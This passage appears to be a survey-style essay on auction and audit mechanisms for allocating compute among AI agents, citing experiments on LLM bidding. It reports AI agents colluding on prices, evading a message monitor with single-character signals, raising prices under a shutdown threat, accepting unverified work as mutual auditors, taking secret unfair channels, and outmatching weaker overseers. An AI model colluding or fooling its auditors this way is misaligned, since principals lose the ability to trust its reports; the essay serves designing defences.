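Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed bids and changed the instructions. The errors in the table are average distances between bid and value, whether the bid was too high or too low.

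| Change to the instructions | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what follows from winning and from losing | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| Explain that the bid decides whether the bidder wins, not what it pays | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Ask the model to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Ask the model what the others will bid | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tell the model to avoid risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

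The first two changes helped, although the evidence falls just short of statistical significance after correcting for all 20 changes tested. Explaining the payment rule takes a principal only a sentence or two. Asking for more reasoning is less reliable, and asking a model to think about its rivals made its bids worse.

The written plans were a poor guide to whether a change to the instructions had improved the bids. When the instructions asked about worst cases, the share of plans that mentioned them rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly improved. Bids did improve when the instructions explained that the bid doesn't set the price, though none of the 600 plans repeated the point. A principal should therefore test its agents on examples with known values and look at what they bid.

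Newer models make fewer of these errors. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; updated September 2026) compared five models with people in earlier laboratory experiments. In second-price auctions, the average error was 8.7% of the average correct bid for GPT-4o, 0.2% for GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, and 55% for the small Llama 3 8B. People were off by roughly 6%, usually by bidding too much, while most of the models that made errors bid too little.

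GPT-5-mini was much less accurate in auctions where it had to infer the item's value. The item was worth the same to every bidder, but each saw only a rough estimate of that value. The model's error rose to 15% under second-price rules and to 30% when the winner paid its own bid. Research proposals are closer to this case, because nobody tells the agent what its project is worth. Capable models therefore probably have more trouble estimating value than understanding the auction.

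### Efficient results from untruthful bids

A principal can't tell whether bids are truthful just by checking that the right agent won. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two Llama models. The agent with the highest value won every time. The winner bid its exact value of 90 in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one with Llama 3.1 8B, where winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

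The untruthful bids did no harm because the next-highest value was only 65. If a rival had bid 85, a bid of 75 would have lost to a less valuable use. The perfect record is also limited evidence because it comes from repeating almost the same auction. Still, the results show that replacing the model behind an agent can change how truthfully the agent bids, even if the rules and the winners stay the same.

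### Bidding for a share

Some systems use proportional sharing, in which each agent pays its bid and receives a share of the resource equal to its fraction of the total bids. An agent does best by bidding less than the resource is worth to it. Suppose a whole block is worth 100 credits to each of two agents, and half a block is worth 50. If both bid 25, each receives half the block and gains 25 credits after paying. Neither can do better by changing its bid alone, so these bids are a Nash equilibrium.

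When the agents' values differ, their equilibrium shares are proportional to those values. If the block is worth 80 to A and 60 to B, A receives 57% and B receives 43%. The total value is about 71, compared with 80 if A had the whole block. Self-interested bidding can lose up to a quarter of the possible value under this rule.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested how agents built on Gemini bid under proportional sharing. Agents prompted to consider only the current round settled near the equilibrium. Those prompted to maximise their gain over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

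In a third version, both agents bid far below the equilibrium. If both bid 10 in the example, each still gets half the block but gains 40 credits instead of 25, while the principal's revenue falls from 50 to 20. Because the prompt had explained this advantage and advised the agents to signal that they wanted to cooperate, the result shows that the models could carry out such a plan, but not that they would think of it themselves.

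### Learning bidders and their users

A team can also leave the bidding to a program that learns from experience. The team tells the program what winning is worth, and over many auctions the program favours the bids that would have earned the most.

Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan showed in 2022 that in repeated second-price auctions, users can gain by misstating their values to the learning algorithms that bid for them. Suppose winning is worth 60 credits to A's team and 50 to B's. Once A's bidder wins every round, B's bidder earns nothing from any bid below A's, so it never learns to raise its bids to 50. If B's team instead tells its bidder that winning is worth 100, that bidder will learn to bid high and win. A's bidder may then stop improving while its bids average, say, 40. B's team pays an average of 40 credits for compute worth 50 to it, and the compute goes to the team that values it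 less.

Bidding the true value is still best in each separate second-price auction, but the bidding programs don't learn to do it quickly enough. In first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users do best to tell their programs their true values. A principal that expects bidders to use learning programs therefore can't assume that a second-price auction will give it the most honest information. It could supply the programs itself, but it would still depend on the teams to report their values.

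### Buying and reselling unfinished work

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, written mostly by Google researchers, coordinates multi-step tasks using agents that learn how to bid. An agent buys the unfinished task, works on it and sells it to the next agent. The agent that finishes the task collects the final reward. Each agent's profit is its resale price or the final reward, minus what it paid for the task and the cost of its compute.

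Suppose a finished task is worth 100 credits. C can complete the last step at a cost of 10, so the unfinished task is worth 90 to C. If B's step costs 20 and B can then sell the task to C for 90, the task is worth 70 to B. Prices thus pass the final reward back to everyone who contributed.

An earlier theory from 2020 showed that second-price auctions could coordinate such a chain perfectly if every agent had an exact clone. With two identical agents at the last step, both would bid 90 and the winner would pay 90, so B would receive the full value of its work. But the winner would then make no profit and have no reason to take part. Owners also wouldn't enter clones of their own agents, because competition between the two would eliminate the owner's profit.

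Having no competition is worse, because if C is the only buyer, it can offer almost nothing. B then can't recover its 20 credits and drops out, and the agents before B lose their buyer in turn. This happened in a simulated translation market with one agent for each step. Ordinary second-price auctions kept the market going only because the platform paid each seller the highest bid while charging the buyer the second-highest. The platform covered the difference, which reached $0.88 at one step of a task with a final reward of $1.

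The market recovered when at least two agents with slightly different costs competed at each step. The researchers then used first-price auctions, which need no subsidy. An agent profits in these auctions only by bidding less than its value, which is called bid shading. In the most successful learning method, the agent bids a fraction of its estimated value, lowers the fraction after each win and raises it after each loss. For example, an agent with an estimated value of 60 and a fraction of 80% bids 48. If it wins, it might cut the fraction to 72% and bid about 43 next time.

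Shading can put bids in the wrong order. If agent A's project is worth 80 and A bids 70% of that, its bid of 56 loses to a bid of 57 from agent B, which bids 95% of its project's value of 60. The principal can tell from the bids which project is worth more only if the agents shade by similar amounts or the difference in value is large.

The researchers tested the market on two question-answering tasks. In one, agents searched four separate collections of documents. In the other, each agent could read a single paragraph.

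| System | Success with four collections | Cost per task (cents) | Success with single paragraphs | Cost per task (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.03 | 84.8% | 0.04 |
| One agent, large model | 78.8% | 1.06 | 91.2% | 1.68 |
| Market of small models, win-or-lose rule | 73.4% | 0.10 | 85.0% | 0.34 |
| Market of small models, standard reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 0.05 | 58.0% | 0.29 |

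Whether the market was useful depended on the learning method. Standard reinforcement learning compared each profit with a running average and lowered the next bid when the profit fell below it. As competition grew, even a winning bid could earn less than the average, so agents could learn to bid less after a win.

The better method's results are promising, especially on the first task, but they don't show that the agents could judge their own value. A central model first rated how useful each agent would be, on a scale from 0 to 10. A small neural network then set each agent's price, so the language models didn't learn to bid. The central model accounted for almost half the cost of the first task and about 94% of the second. The comparison doesn't include a simple router that gives the work to the agent with the highest rating, so it's unclear how much the auction contributed. In MarketBench,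 a central router did about as well as bidding.

A third experiment, on competition mathematics, used the auction to decide how much compute each problem got. An agent that proposed submitting the current answer bid against others that proposed improving it further. This method solved 74.8% of the problems with an average of 0.28 revisions each. Always revising twice solved 71.8%, and letting a language model decide when to revise solved 72.6% with an average of 0.24 revisions. Using more compute on the problems most likely to benefit was therefore better than using the same amount on all of them.

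In all these experiments, the bidders considered only the profit from the current sale. The experiments don't show how well the market would work if agents planned further ahead or coordinated their bids.

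## Agents that collude or bid under several identities

The proof that an agent does best by bidding truthfully in a second-price auction holds the other bids fixed, so it doesn't cover a group of agents that coordinate their bids, which economists call a bidding ring. When A, B and C bid 60, 50 and 40 credits for a block of compute, A wins and pays 50. If B and C bid zero instead, A gets the block for nothing, and the three agents can share the 50 credits it saves.

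### How a ring shares its gains

The members of a ring may not know each other's values, so they need a way to decide who should win. Daniel Graham and Robert Marshall described one in 1987. An organiser pays every member the same sum in advance and then holds a private second-price auction among them. Only the winner bids in the real auction, and it pays the organiser the amount the ring saved it. In the example, A pays the organiser 50 credits, which covers advance payments of 16.7 credits to each member. Members do best to report their true values to the organiser, as in any second-price auction.

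In a 1992 article on first-price auctions, Preston McAfee and John McMillan considered bidding rings whose members can't pay each other. Under fairly general assumptions, the members can do no better than to all bid the lowest price the seller will accept and let the winner be picked at random. Taking turns has the same effect on average.

| Average per auction | A gains | B gains | C gains | Principal collects | Value of funded project |
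|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Ring with payments | 26.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0 | 80 |
| Ring that takes turns | 20 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 60 |

A ring whose members pay each other takes the principal's revenue but still sends the compute to the best project. If credits are only ledger entries, the principal loses little immediately, though prices no longer reflect how scarce compute is. A ring whose members take turns winning also wastes compute on worse projects. A ban on transfers could therefore make a ring less profitable for its members but more harmful to the principal. It would also stop agents from pooling credits the way researchers did at Google Brain.

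### Who gains by breaking the agreement

A second-price auction makes taking turns easy. When it is B's turn, B can bid 100 and still pay nothing, as long as the others bid zero. If A tried to take the block, it would pay 100 for something worth 60 to it, so the members don't need to trust or punish each other.

In a first-price auction, B has to bid low, say 1 credit, to profit. A can then take the block with a bid of 2 and gain 58. If the ring then collapses, A loses about 10 credits in each later auction, so A gains by cheating unless it expects at least six more auctions. Marc Robinson pointed out this difference between the two formats in 1985. An agent that will soon be replaced is therefore an unreliable partner in a first-price ring, but not in a second-price one. The principal has to weigh this advantage of first-price auctions against the bid shading they cause.

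Agents that pool credits must trust each other under either format. An agent that lends its balance expects the borrower to return the favour, but a borrower that is about to be retired gains by defaulting.

A reserve price limits how far a ring can lower the price. Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the principal cares only about revenue, and an unsold block is worth nothing. Against three honest bidders, the best reserve is 50, which brings in 53 credits on average. Against a ring of all three, the same reserve brings in 44. A reserve of 63 brings in 47, but leaves the block unsold 25% of the time instead of 12.5%. Graham and Marshall likewise found that the seller's best reserve rises with the size of the ring.

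### Rings without an auction

In the favoured-agent mechanism, C gets the block without an audit unless a rival reports more than 40 points. If A and B, whose projects are worth 80 and 60, both report 40, C wins and the principal gets 40 points instead of 72. But A could gain its private benefit of 20 by reporting the truth and passing the audit, and B could do the same if A reported 40. C would therefore have to pay each of them at least 20, or 40 in total, for a block that brings it only 20. Colluding is worthwhile only if C's private benefit is above 40 or if the agents share an owner who prefers C's project.

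Collusion also does limited damage when two agents compete under a ceiling of 400 GPU-hours. The lower request wins, and the winner is granted the amount of the losing request or the ceiling, whichever is less. The agent that needs more would get nothing anyway, so it can help its partner by requesting over 400. The winner then receives the full 400 and can return the favour later. This reduces the principal's expected gain from 277 GPU-hours to 256, and the ceiling prevents any further loss.

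### Collusion-proof rules

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort gave a general treatment of collusion in 1997, modelling it as a secret contract among the agents. Colluding agents hide information from each other as well as from the principal, so the contract must also get truthful reports from them. A rule is collusion-proof if the agents can't do better by writing such a contract.

In 2006 Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim showed that in many settings collusion need not reduce the principal's payoff. Their solution in effect sells the decision to the agents as a group. Suppose A, B and C together pay 45 credits for the block whatever they report, and their reports determine only who gets it and how they split the payment. No joint lie can reduce the total, so the group does best when the block goes to the agent that values it most.

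This result assumes that the agents start colluding only after they agree to take part, since otherwise they could refuse together until the price fell. It also assumes they can pay their shares when they don't get the block. The agent that values the block most may still not have the best project.

The theory describes rings that reach an agreement, but agents may also collude without one. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that language models acting as sellers have arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude and without communicating. The usual definitions of a collusion-proof rule don't cover such cases.

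### Auditors that protect the agents they check

An agent may also collude with its auditor. In a 1986 article on hierarchies, Jean Tirole modelled a supervisor who can hide evidence about an agent but can't forge it. Suppose an auditor can prove that an agent's claim is false, and the agent would lose its private benefit of 20 if the auditor did so. The agent would pay up to 20 credits to keep the proof secret, so the principal must offer the auditor at least 20 for it. If the auditor would receive only half the value of a secret payment, a reward of 10 is enough. The principal can also reduce the agent's stake, for example by making grants smaller.

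If auditors can invent evidence, they could collect the reward by accusing honest agents. To prevent this, the principal could reward only evidence that it can reproduce, such as a test that the accused agent's code fails.

An auditor that is a copy of the same model as the agent might accept a weak argument without a bribe, because it would have made the same argument. A reward for exposing lies can't fix that. If one team owns both the agent and the auditor, the reward only returns part of what the team loses when the auditor exposes a lie. The principal should therefore choose an auditor with a different owner and, if possible, a different model.

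In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested pairs of language-model agents that checked each other's work over several rounds. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete log, but the log never fitted within the 200-character message limit. Agents earned points for correct verdicts, and accepting the work usually earned the most. Cahyono called a round collusive if both agents accepted. After a pair had two collusive rounds, Cahyono saved its history and restarted the pair under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents then accepted unverified work.

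| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward ends, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each violation costs 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward ends, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent only partly solved the problem. With no reward, the newcomer always followed the rule, but its partner kept accepting unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, even though the newcomer was a different model.

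These agents broke a rule that made their task impossible, which is less serious than hiding a lie. When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faulty work, the agents that had colluded accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence that bad auditing habits persist in memory than that auditors will cover up false claims. A principal can clear an auditor's memory between audits, and should make sure the auditor can follow its rules.

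### One owner with several identities

A ring needs at least two parties, but an owner can get some of the same advantages alone by running copies of an agent under different names. This can help when several blocks are for sale, but not in a second-price auction for one block, where a second bid from the same owner can only raise the price that owner pays.

Suppose A and B each need two blocks, and the pair is worth 100 credits to A and 60 to B. Under the VCG mechanism, A wins and pays 60, the value that B loses. But B could enter under two names, each bidding 100 for a single block, and together they would outbid A. If one of the names were removed, the other bidders could win blocks they had bid at most 100 for. They win that much with both names present, so each name pays nothing. B gets the pair free, although A values it more.

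The trick backfires if C also bids 90 for a single block. Each of B's names then displaces C and pays 90, so B spends 180 credits on something worth 60. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) proves that VCG still finds the best allocation if every bidder follows a particular cautious strategy. That strategy rules out overbidding of this kind, but an agent that can see or predict its rivals' bids has less reason to be cautious.

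Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara studied these "false-name bids" in the early 2000s. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) reports that no auction for bundles can be both immune to false names and always efficient. According to *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019), earlier work found that, under reasonable conditions, an immune auction of m items can guarantee at most 2 / (m + 1) of the best possible value, which is a fifth for nine blocks.

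False names are even more useful where agents pay nothing:

- In a lottery among three agents, a second entry raises an agent's chance of winning from 33% to 50%.
- In the shortlist lottery with a 50% penalty, where A and B always make the list and C makes it 46% of the time, a second entry raises C's chance of winning from 15% to 27%. If the principal keeps the same rule, its average falls from about 65 points to 62.
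- An agent with two accounts gets two starting balances of credits, or six "high value" labels instead of three.
- If the principal draws its favoured agent at random, an owner with three of the five names has a 60% chance of being favoured.

The remedy in each case is to attach the ticket, quota or balance to an accountable owner instead of an agent. The owner can then run as many copies as it likes, but they all draw on one budget, and a penalty for one reduces what is left for the rest. The principal must still decide the size of each owner's budget. Equal budgets would be unfair to a team of fifty competing with a team of two, and would encourage the larger team to split up. Budgets based on something hard to fake, such as the number of staff, would avoid this.

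Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, traced 40 bidding identities in auctions on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum to 23 operators. Grouping the identities by operator raised a standard index of market concentration from 0.066 to 0.228. Some pairs of identities looked collusive because their bids were almost perfectly correlated and they rarely outbid each other, but each of those pairs had a single operator and was lawful. Xu and colleagues argue that bids can't reliably distinguish collusion from one operator using several identities, so a regulator should count the independent decision-makers.

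*Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (2026) takes a related approach to auctions that spread through a network of buyers. To make its rule collusion-proof, the paper adds a charge for the first buyer in the ordering. The charge depends only on buyers who couldn't have colluded with that first buyer.

### Similar agents as checks on each other

Similarity can also help the principal. Suppose A and B work on related problems, so their proposals are either both good or both poor 80% of the time. The principal funds every proposal that its agent calls good, and funding brings an agent 20 points. The principal also adds a bet in which an agent that says "good" gains 7 credits if the other agent also says "good" and loses 28 if it doesn't.

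If B is honest, A breaks even on the bet when its proposal is good, because 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 28 = 0. When its proposal is poor, A loses an average of 0.8 × 28 − 0.2 × 7 = 21 credits by calling it good, more than the 20 it gains from funding. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a principal can often use bets like this to get truthful reports and leave the agents no information rent. Peer prediction uses a similar idea, rewarding agents according to how their reports compare.

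The bets need to be much larger if the agents are less alike. When the proposals match only 55% of the time, an agent must be able to gain 99 credits or lose 121 for the same rule to work, and few agents have 121 credits.

Collusion defeats the bet, because if A and B always say "good", each collects 7 credits and its funding every time. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, since an agent that admits to a poor proposal gets nothing. Laffont and Martimort found in 2000 that collusion prevents the principal from taking the whole information rent, even when the agents' information is correlated.

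Similar language models might collude without exchanging messages. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 models to choose the same answer as an unseen partner. The models often did as well as people, and models from the same family did substantially better together. The models did worse on questions where the obvious answer depended on culture. Agents that wanted to take turns could use the same ability to settle on an obvious order, such as alphabetical.

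The evidence from bidding is weaker. Xu and colleagues had 20 models bid in simulated first-price auctions, each under three different prompts. They removed the part of each bid that the item's visible features could explain. At a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random, the remaining parts had an average correlation of 0.053 between two copies of the same model and almost exactly zero between different models. At the more common temperature of 1, the correlation between copies disappeared.

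Such correlation is hard to notice because each agent's bids look normal when viewed alone. If two bids are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the higher one averages 67 when they are independent but only 50 when they are always identical. A correlation of 0.053 would have a far smaller effect.

Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes, so two of them may both rate a bad proposal as good. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Spiro in which the forecasting errors of three independently developed models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.78.

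### Sellers that could send messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) put five selling agents and five buying agents in a simulated metals market for 30 rounds. Each unit cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how many of the 150 possible sales took place, calculated from the average price and total profit.

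| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Implied sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and urgency | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

When sellers could message each other, they coordinated more, and their asking prices rose and converged. In the oversight condition, another model read the messages and could limit them to five characters if it saw clear collusion. This reduced coordination, although some sellers kept signalling with single characters such as a downward arrow. In the urgency condition, sellers received a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission them if they didn't keep their margins high. This raised prices even under oversight.

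Sellers that all used GPT-4.1 coordinated more than those that all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they sold at a higher average price ($91.44 compared with $88.63). A mixed group sold at an average of $89.37 and had the highest average profit of the three.

Sellers that coordinated often earned less, because their high prices put buyers off. The difference is uncertain, since the 95% intervals for profit overlap ($381 to $521 with messages and $385 to $919 without). Even if it is real, it offers little protection to a principal that auctions compute, because colluding buyers don't lose sales as these sellers did. If every bidder for a block bids low and there is no reserve price, one of them still gets the block.

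### Newer experiments

Most of the 2026 experiments also study sellers that set prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that two agents instructed to consider long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The premium fell to 10% when one agent considered only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's prices. When all the agents considered long-run profit, the premium was 36% with three agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one barely reduced the premium, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

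For a compute auction, this suggests admitting more independent bidders and hiding each bidder's past bids from the others. The principal could still let agents check the price by giving the full record to an outside auditor or publishing it after a delay.

Mixing models is a less reliable defence. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers, using inexpensive models from four companies. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none because they set prices above the monopoly level. Mixed markets were not significantly less collusive on average, although the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive. Adding Gemini tended to make a market more collusive because it set high prices that the others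 could follow.

Two experiments are closer to the problem of sharing compute. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models a private channel or secret advice in two games, one of which has agents share a renewable resource. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time, even though the offer described the tools as unfair to the other players. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused, but they accepted the channel 100% and 58% of the time when the offer didn't mention unfairness. In games between small open models, the allied agents outscored the others.

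Agents that have a chance to collude don't always benefit from it. In *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents allocated hospital resources, divided up software tasks and scheduled meetings. Two agents given a private channel but no instruction to collude gained some advantage over the rest with 11 of 19 models, which is close to chance. When prompted to maximise their joint reward, they gained an advantage with 15. Agents often planned to collude but then didn't act on the plan. Coalitions were more effective when they included the agent that controlled the hospitals' shared supplies.

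A principal probably can't stop collusion just by forbidding it. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prompt that prohibited collusion didn't reduce it, but external enforcement did. Nakamura and colleagues significantly reduced collusion by auditing the private channel. Checking agents' claims also worked against coalitions that spread false information.

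## Agents more capable than their auditors

In the earlier calculations, an audit always revealed whether a claim was true. Real audits miss some lies, and they probably miss more when there is a capability gap, meaning the agent is better at the work than its auditor.

### Audits that miss some lies

Suppose an audit catches a false claim with probability q. A liar now keeps its gain if the principal doesn't audit it and also if the audit fails, so the condition for deterring lies becomes

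audit rate ≥ gain / (q × (gain + penalty))

The table shows the rates for an agent that gains 20 points from a false claim.

| Lies an audit catches | Audit rate needed with a penalty of 20 | Audit rate needed with a penalty of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 56% | 28% |
| 70% | 71% | 36% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 30% | Impossible | 83% |
| 10% | Impossible | Impossible |

If the penalty equals the gain from lying and audits catch fewer than half of all lies, an agent still gains on average by lying, even when the principal audits every claim. A heavier penalty can make up for the low detection rate. If audits catch 10% of lies, the principal can deter lying by auditing every claim and setting the penalty at 180 points, nine times the gain.

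A penalty that heavy can deter honest agents if they sometimes fail audits. If 5% of honest agents fail, an honest agent's average gain drops from 20 points to 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 180 = 10. If 10% fail, it drops to zero, and honest agents have no more reason to apply than liars do.

The chance of detection can also depend on the size of the lie, as in a model from *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018). Suppose the principal audits everyone, and each point of exaggeration adds one percentage point to the chance of detection. B's project is worth 60 points, and B claims 81 to beat A's honest 80. With a penalty of 60, B gains 0.79 × 20 − 0.21 × 60 = 3.2 points on average. Claiming 100 would lose B 12 points on average, so the audit deters that larger lie, but B needs only the smaller one to win the block.

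### Limits on what a claim can win

*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) works out the best rule for a group decision when an audit catches a lie only with probability q. The effective cost of an audit is then its actual cost divided by q. An agent making the best possible claim can have at most 1 / (1 − q) times the worst-placed agent's chance of getting what it wants, which is ten times if audits catch 90% of lies and twice if they catch half. With a larger ratio, the worst-placed agent would gain by lying even if the principal always audited it.

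Limited penalties have the same effect. When it lies, an agent that loses the whole grant half the time loses as much on average as one that always loses half the grant. So if losing the grant is the only penalty, the earlier results for limited penalties apply here, with q replacing the share of its benefit that a liar loses. The principal gives up little when audits miss one lie in ten, but much more when they miss half.

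Auditing the same agent twice may not help. In the model, a second audit reveals nothing new. If audits missed lies independently, two audits that each caught half of all lies would together catch 75%. But two copies of the same AI model are likely to overlook the same things, so the pessimistic assumption is probably more accurate for them.

### Proposals that are hard to judge

As proposals get harder, q can fall and the cost of an audit can rise. An auditor that couldn't have thought of an idea may not notice what is wrong with it, and a pilot run may be too small to show an effect that appears only at full scale. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* suggests that the cost of an audit may also be higher for agents that make large claims backed by extensive documentation. The principal should then subtract the cost of checking each particular claim.

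*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates how often weaker AI systems could successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. The estimates use Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a player with a 400-point advantage should win about ten games in eleven. When the stronger system had a 400-point advantage, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debates, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems. The paper also describes a chain in which each model, once checked, helps to oversee a stronger one.

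If audits caught lies in proposals as often as oversight succeeded in the debates, and the penalty for a caught lie equalled the gain from lying, a principal would have to audit 97% of claims to deter lying. At the success rates in the other three games, even auditing every claim would not be enough. These games are only a rough guide to audits of proposals, but their results differ so much that the kind of check seems to matter as well as the size of the capability gap.

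A capability gap does little harm if the finished work is easy to check. When an agent delivers a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof-checking program can verify every step, no matter how much more capable the agent is than the principal. Someone still has to check that the theorem is the right one. A test of whether a program runs faster is nearly as good, provided the agent can't tamper with the test. But if an agent claims that a new research direction will pay off in two years, the auditor has no such test to run, and a poor first result may not show that the claim is wrong.

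A proof is easy to check once it exists, but an agent's claim that it has an 80% chance of finding one is as hard to verify as any other forecast. The principal should reward such work on delivery or score the forecast against the outcome, and use audits for claims about what the agent has already done. For research directions, the principal could fund work in stages, each with a testable goal. Agents would then have a reason to propose easy goals, so the principal would need to judge whether those goals are worth reaching.

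### When the stronger agent wins

A more capable agent should often get more compute because it can do more with it, but skill at winning compute is different from skill at using it. Suppose a principal has 1,000 GPU-hours to allocate. A strong agent can produce 50 points with 500 GPU-hours and 60 with all 1,000, while a weaker agent can produce 30 with 500. Splitting the hours evenly yields 80 points, but if the strong agent wins them all, the principal gets only 60.

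An agent can win an auction by predicting what its rivals will do. Suppose a block of compute is worth 60 credits to A and 50 to B, and A always bids 70% of its value in a first-price auction. If B can predict A's bid of 42, it can win by bidding 43. The prediction wouldn't help B in a second-price auction, where A bids its full value of 60. An agent may also be able to predict which claims an auditor will examine and exaggerate the others, so the principal should choose some of the claims to audit at random.

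School admissions raise a similar problem. *Leveling the Playing Field* analyses a rule that Boston used to assign students to schools. Families could gain by ranking schools strategically, and in the paper's model, students who reported their true preferences lost priority to those who did so. This is a fairness argument for truthful mechanisms. However, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, found that in large markets where many students have equal priority, many sincere students can still prefer the Boston rule to a truthful one.

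Differences in ability also affect negotiations. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, which develops Claude, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. In two of the four markets, each person had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same items for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. A principal could likewise fund a persuasive proposal without realizing it is a bad deal.

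A more capable model doesn't always negotiate a better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. When they replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share of the joint gain fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to other developers' top models, less than any of its rivals kept. A principal therefore can't tell from general capability scores how large an agent's advantage is.

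Models may also fail to use the information they have. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), negotiating agents that received information about the other side's preferences modelled those preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better terms. Opening offers heavily influenced the final agreements. If a model that judges proposals is equally sensitive to the first number it sees, it should estimate a project's value before it reads the agent's claim.

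A better auditor may not be enough. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that in simulated consumer sales, the choice of seller model affected the outcome much more than the choice of buyer model. An agent pitching a proposal is in a similar position to the seller, and its auditor is in a similar position to the buyer.

### Handicaps and reserved compute

Suppose B writes so persuasively that the principal's judge overrates its proposals by 25 points. B's 60-point project then scores 85 and beats A's, which scores 80. The principal can correct this by subtracting 25 points from B's scores. But if B's advantage disappears, perhaps because the principal has improved its judge, the same correction would reduce an 80-point project from B to 55, and it would lose to a 60-point project from A.

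The principal can estimate the right handicap by comparing B's past scores with B's results. A handicap based on B's record gives B's owner a reason to enter the agent under a new name, so the principal should tie the handicap to the owner.

Another reason for handicaps is that they can raise revenue by making a strong bidder face more competition. *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions* (Athey, Coey and Levin, 2013) gives an example that also works for compute. A block of compute is worth between 0 and 30 points to a strong agent and between 0 and 10 to each of two weaker ones. Each agent must spend 0.75 points to learn its value and enter an ascending auction.

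| Rule | Who enters | Average price | Average value minus entry costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | The strong agent | 0 | 14.25 |
| Reserved for the weaker agents | Both weaker agents | 3.33 | 5.17 |
| A weaker agent wins if it bids at least a third as much as the strong one | All three | 8.33 | 10.25 |

The handicap brings in the most revenue because it gives weaker agents a good enough chance of winning that they enter. But it reduces the value of the outcome by 4 points compared with the open auction. A principal that cares about projects more than credits should handicap a strong agent only if the agent's bids or scores overstate what its projects are worth.

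The example also shows why reserving compute is inefficient. Athey and colleagues estimated the losses from reserving some US Forest Service timber sales for small firms. Reserving a sale reduced its efficiency by 17% and its revenue by 5%. The losses would have been 28% and 30% if the reservation hadn't attracted more small firms. In simulations, small firms bought as much timber with a 6% subsidy for their bids in every auction as they did with reserved sales, while prices were 4% higher and efficiency was 2% greater.

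Subsidies can backfire if they drive strong bidders away. Athey and colleagues cite a study of highway contracts in California, where a subsidy for small businesses raised the state's costs by 3.8%, apparently because fewer large firms took part. A later study of the same programme estimated the increase at less than 1%.

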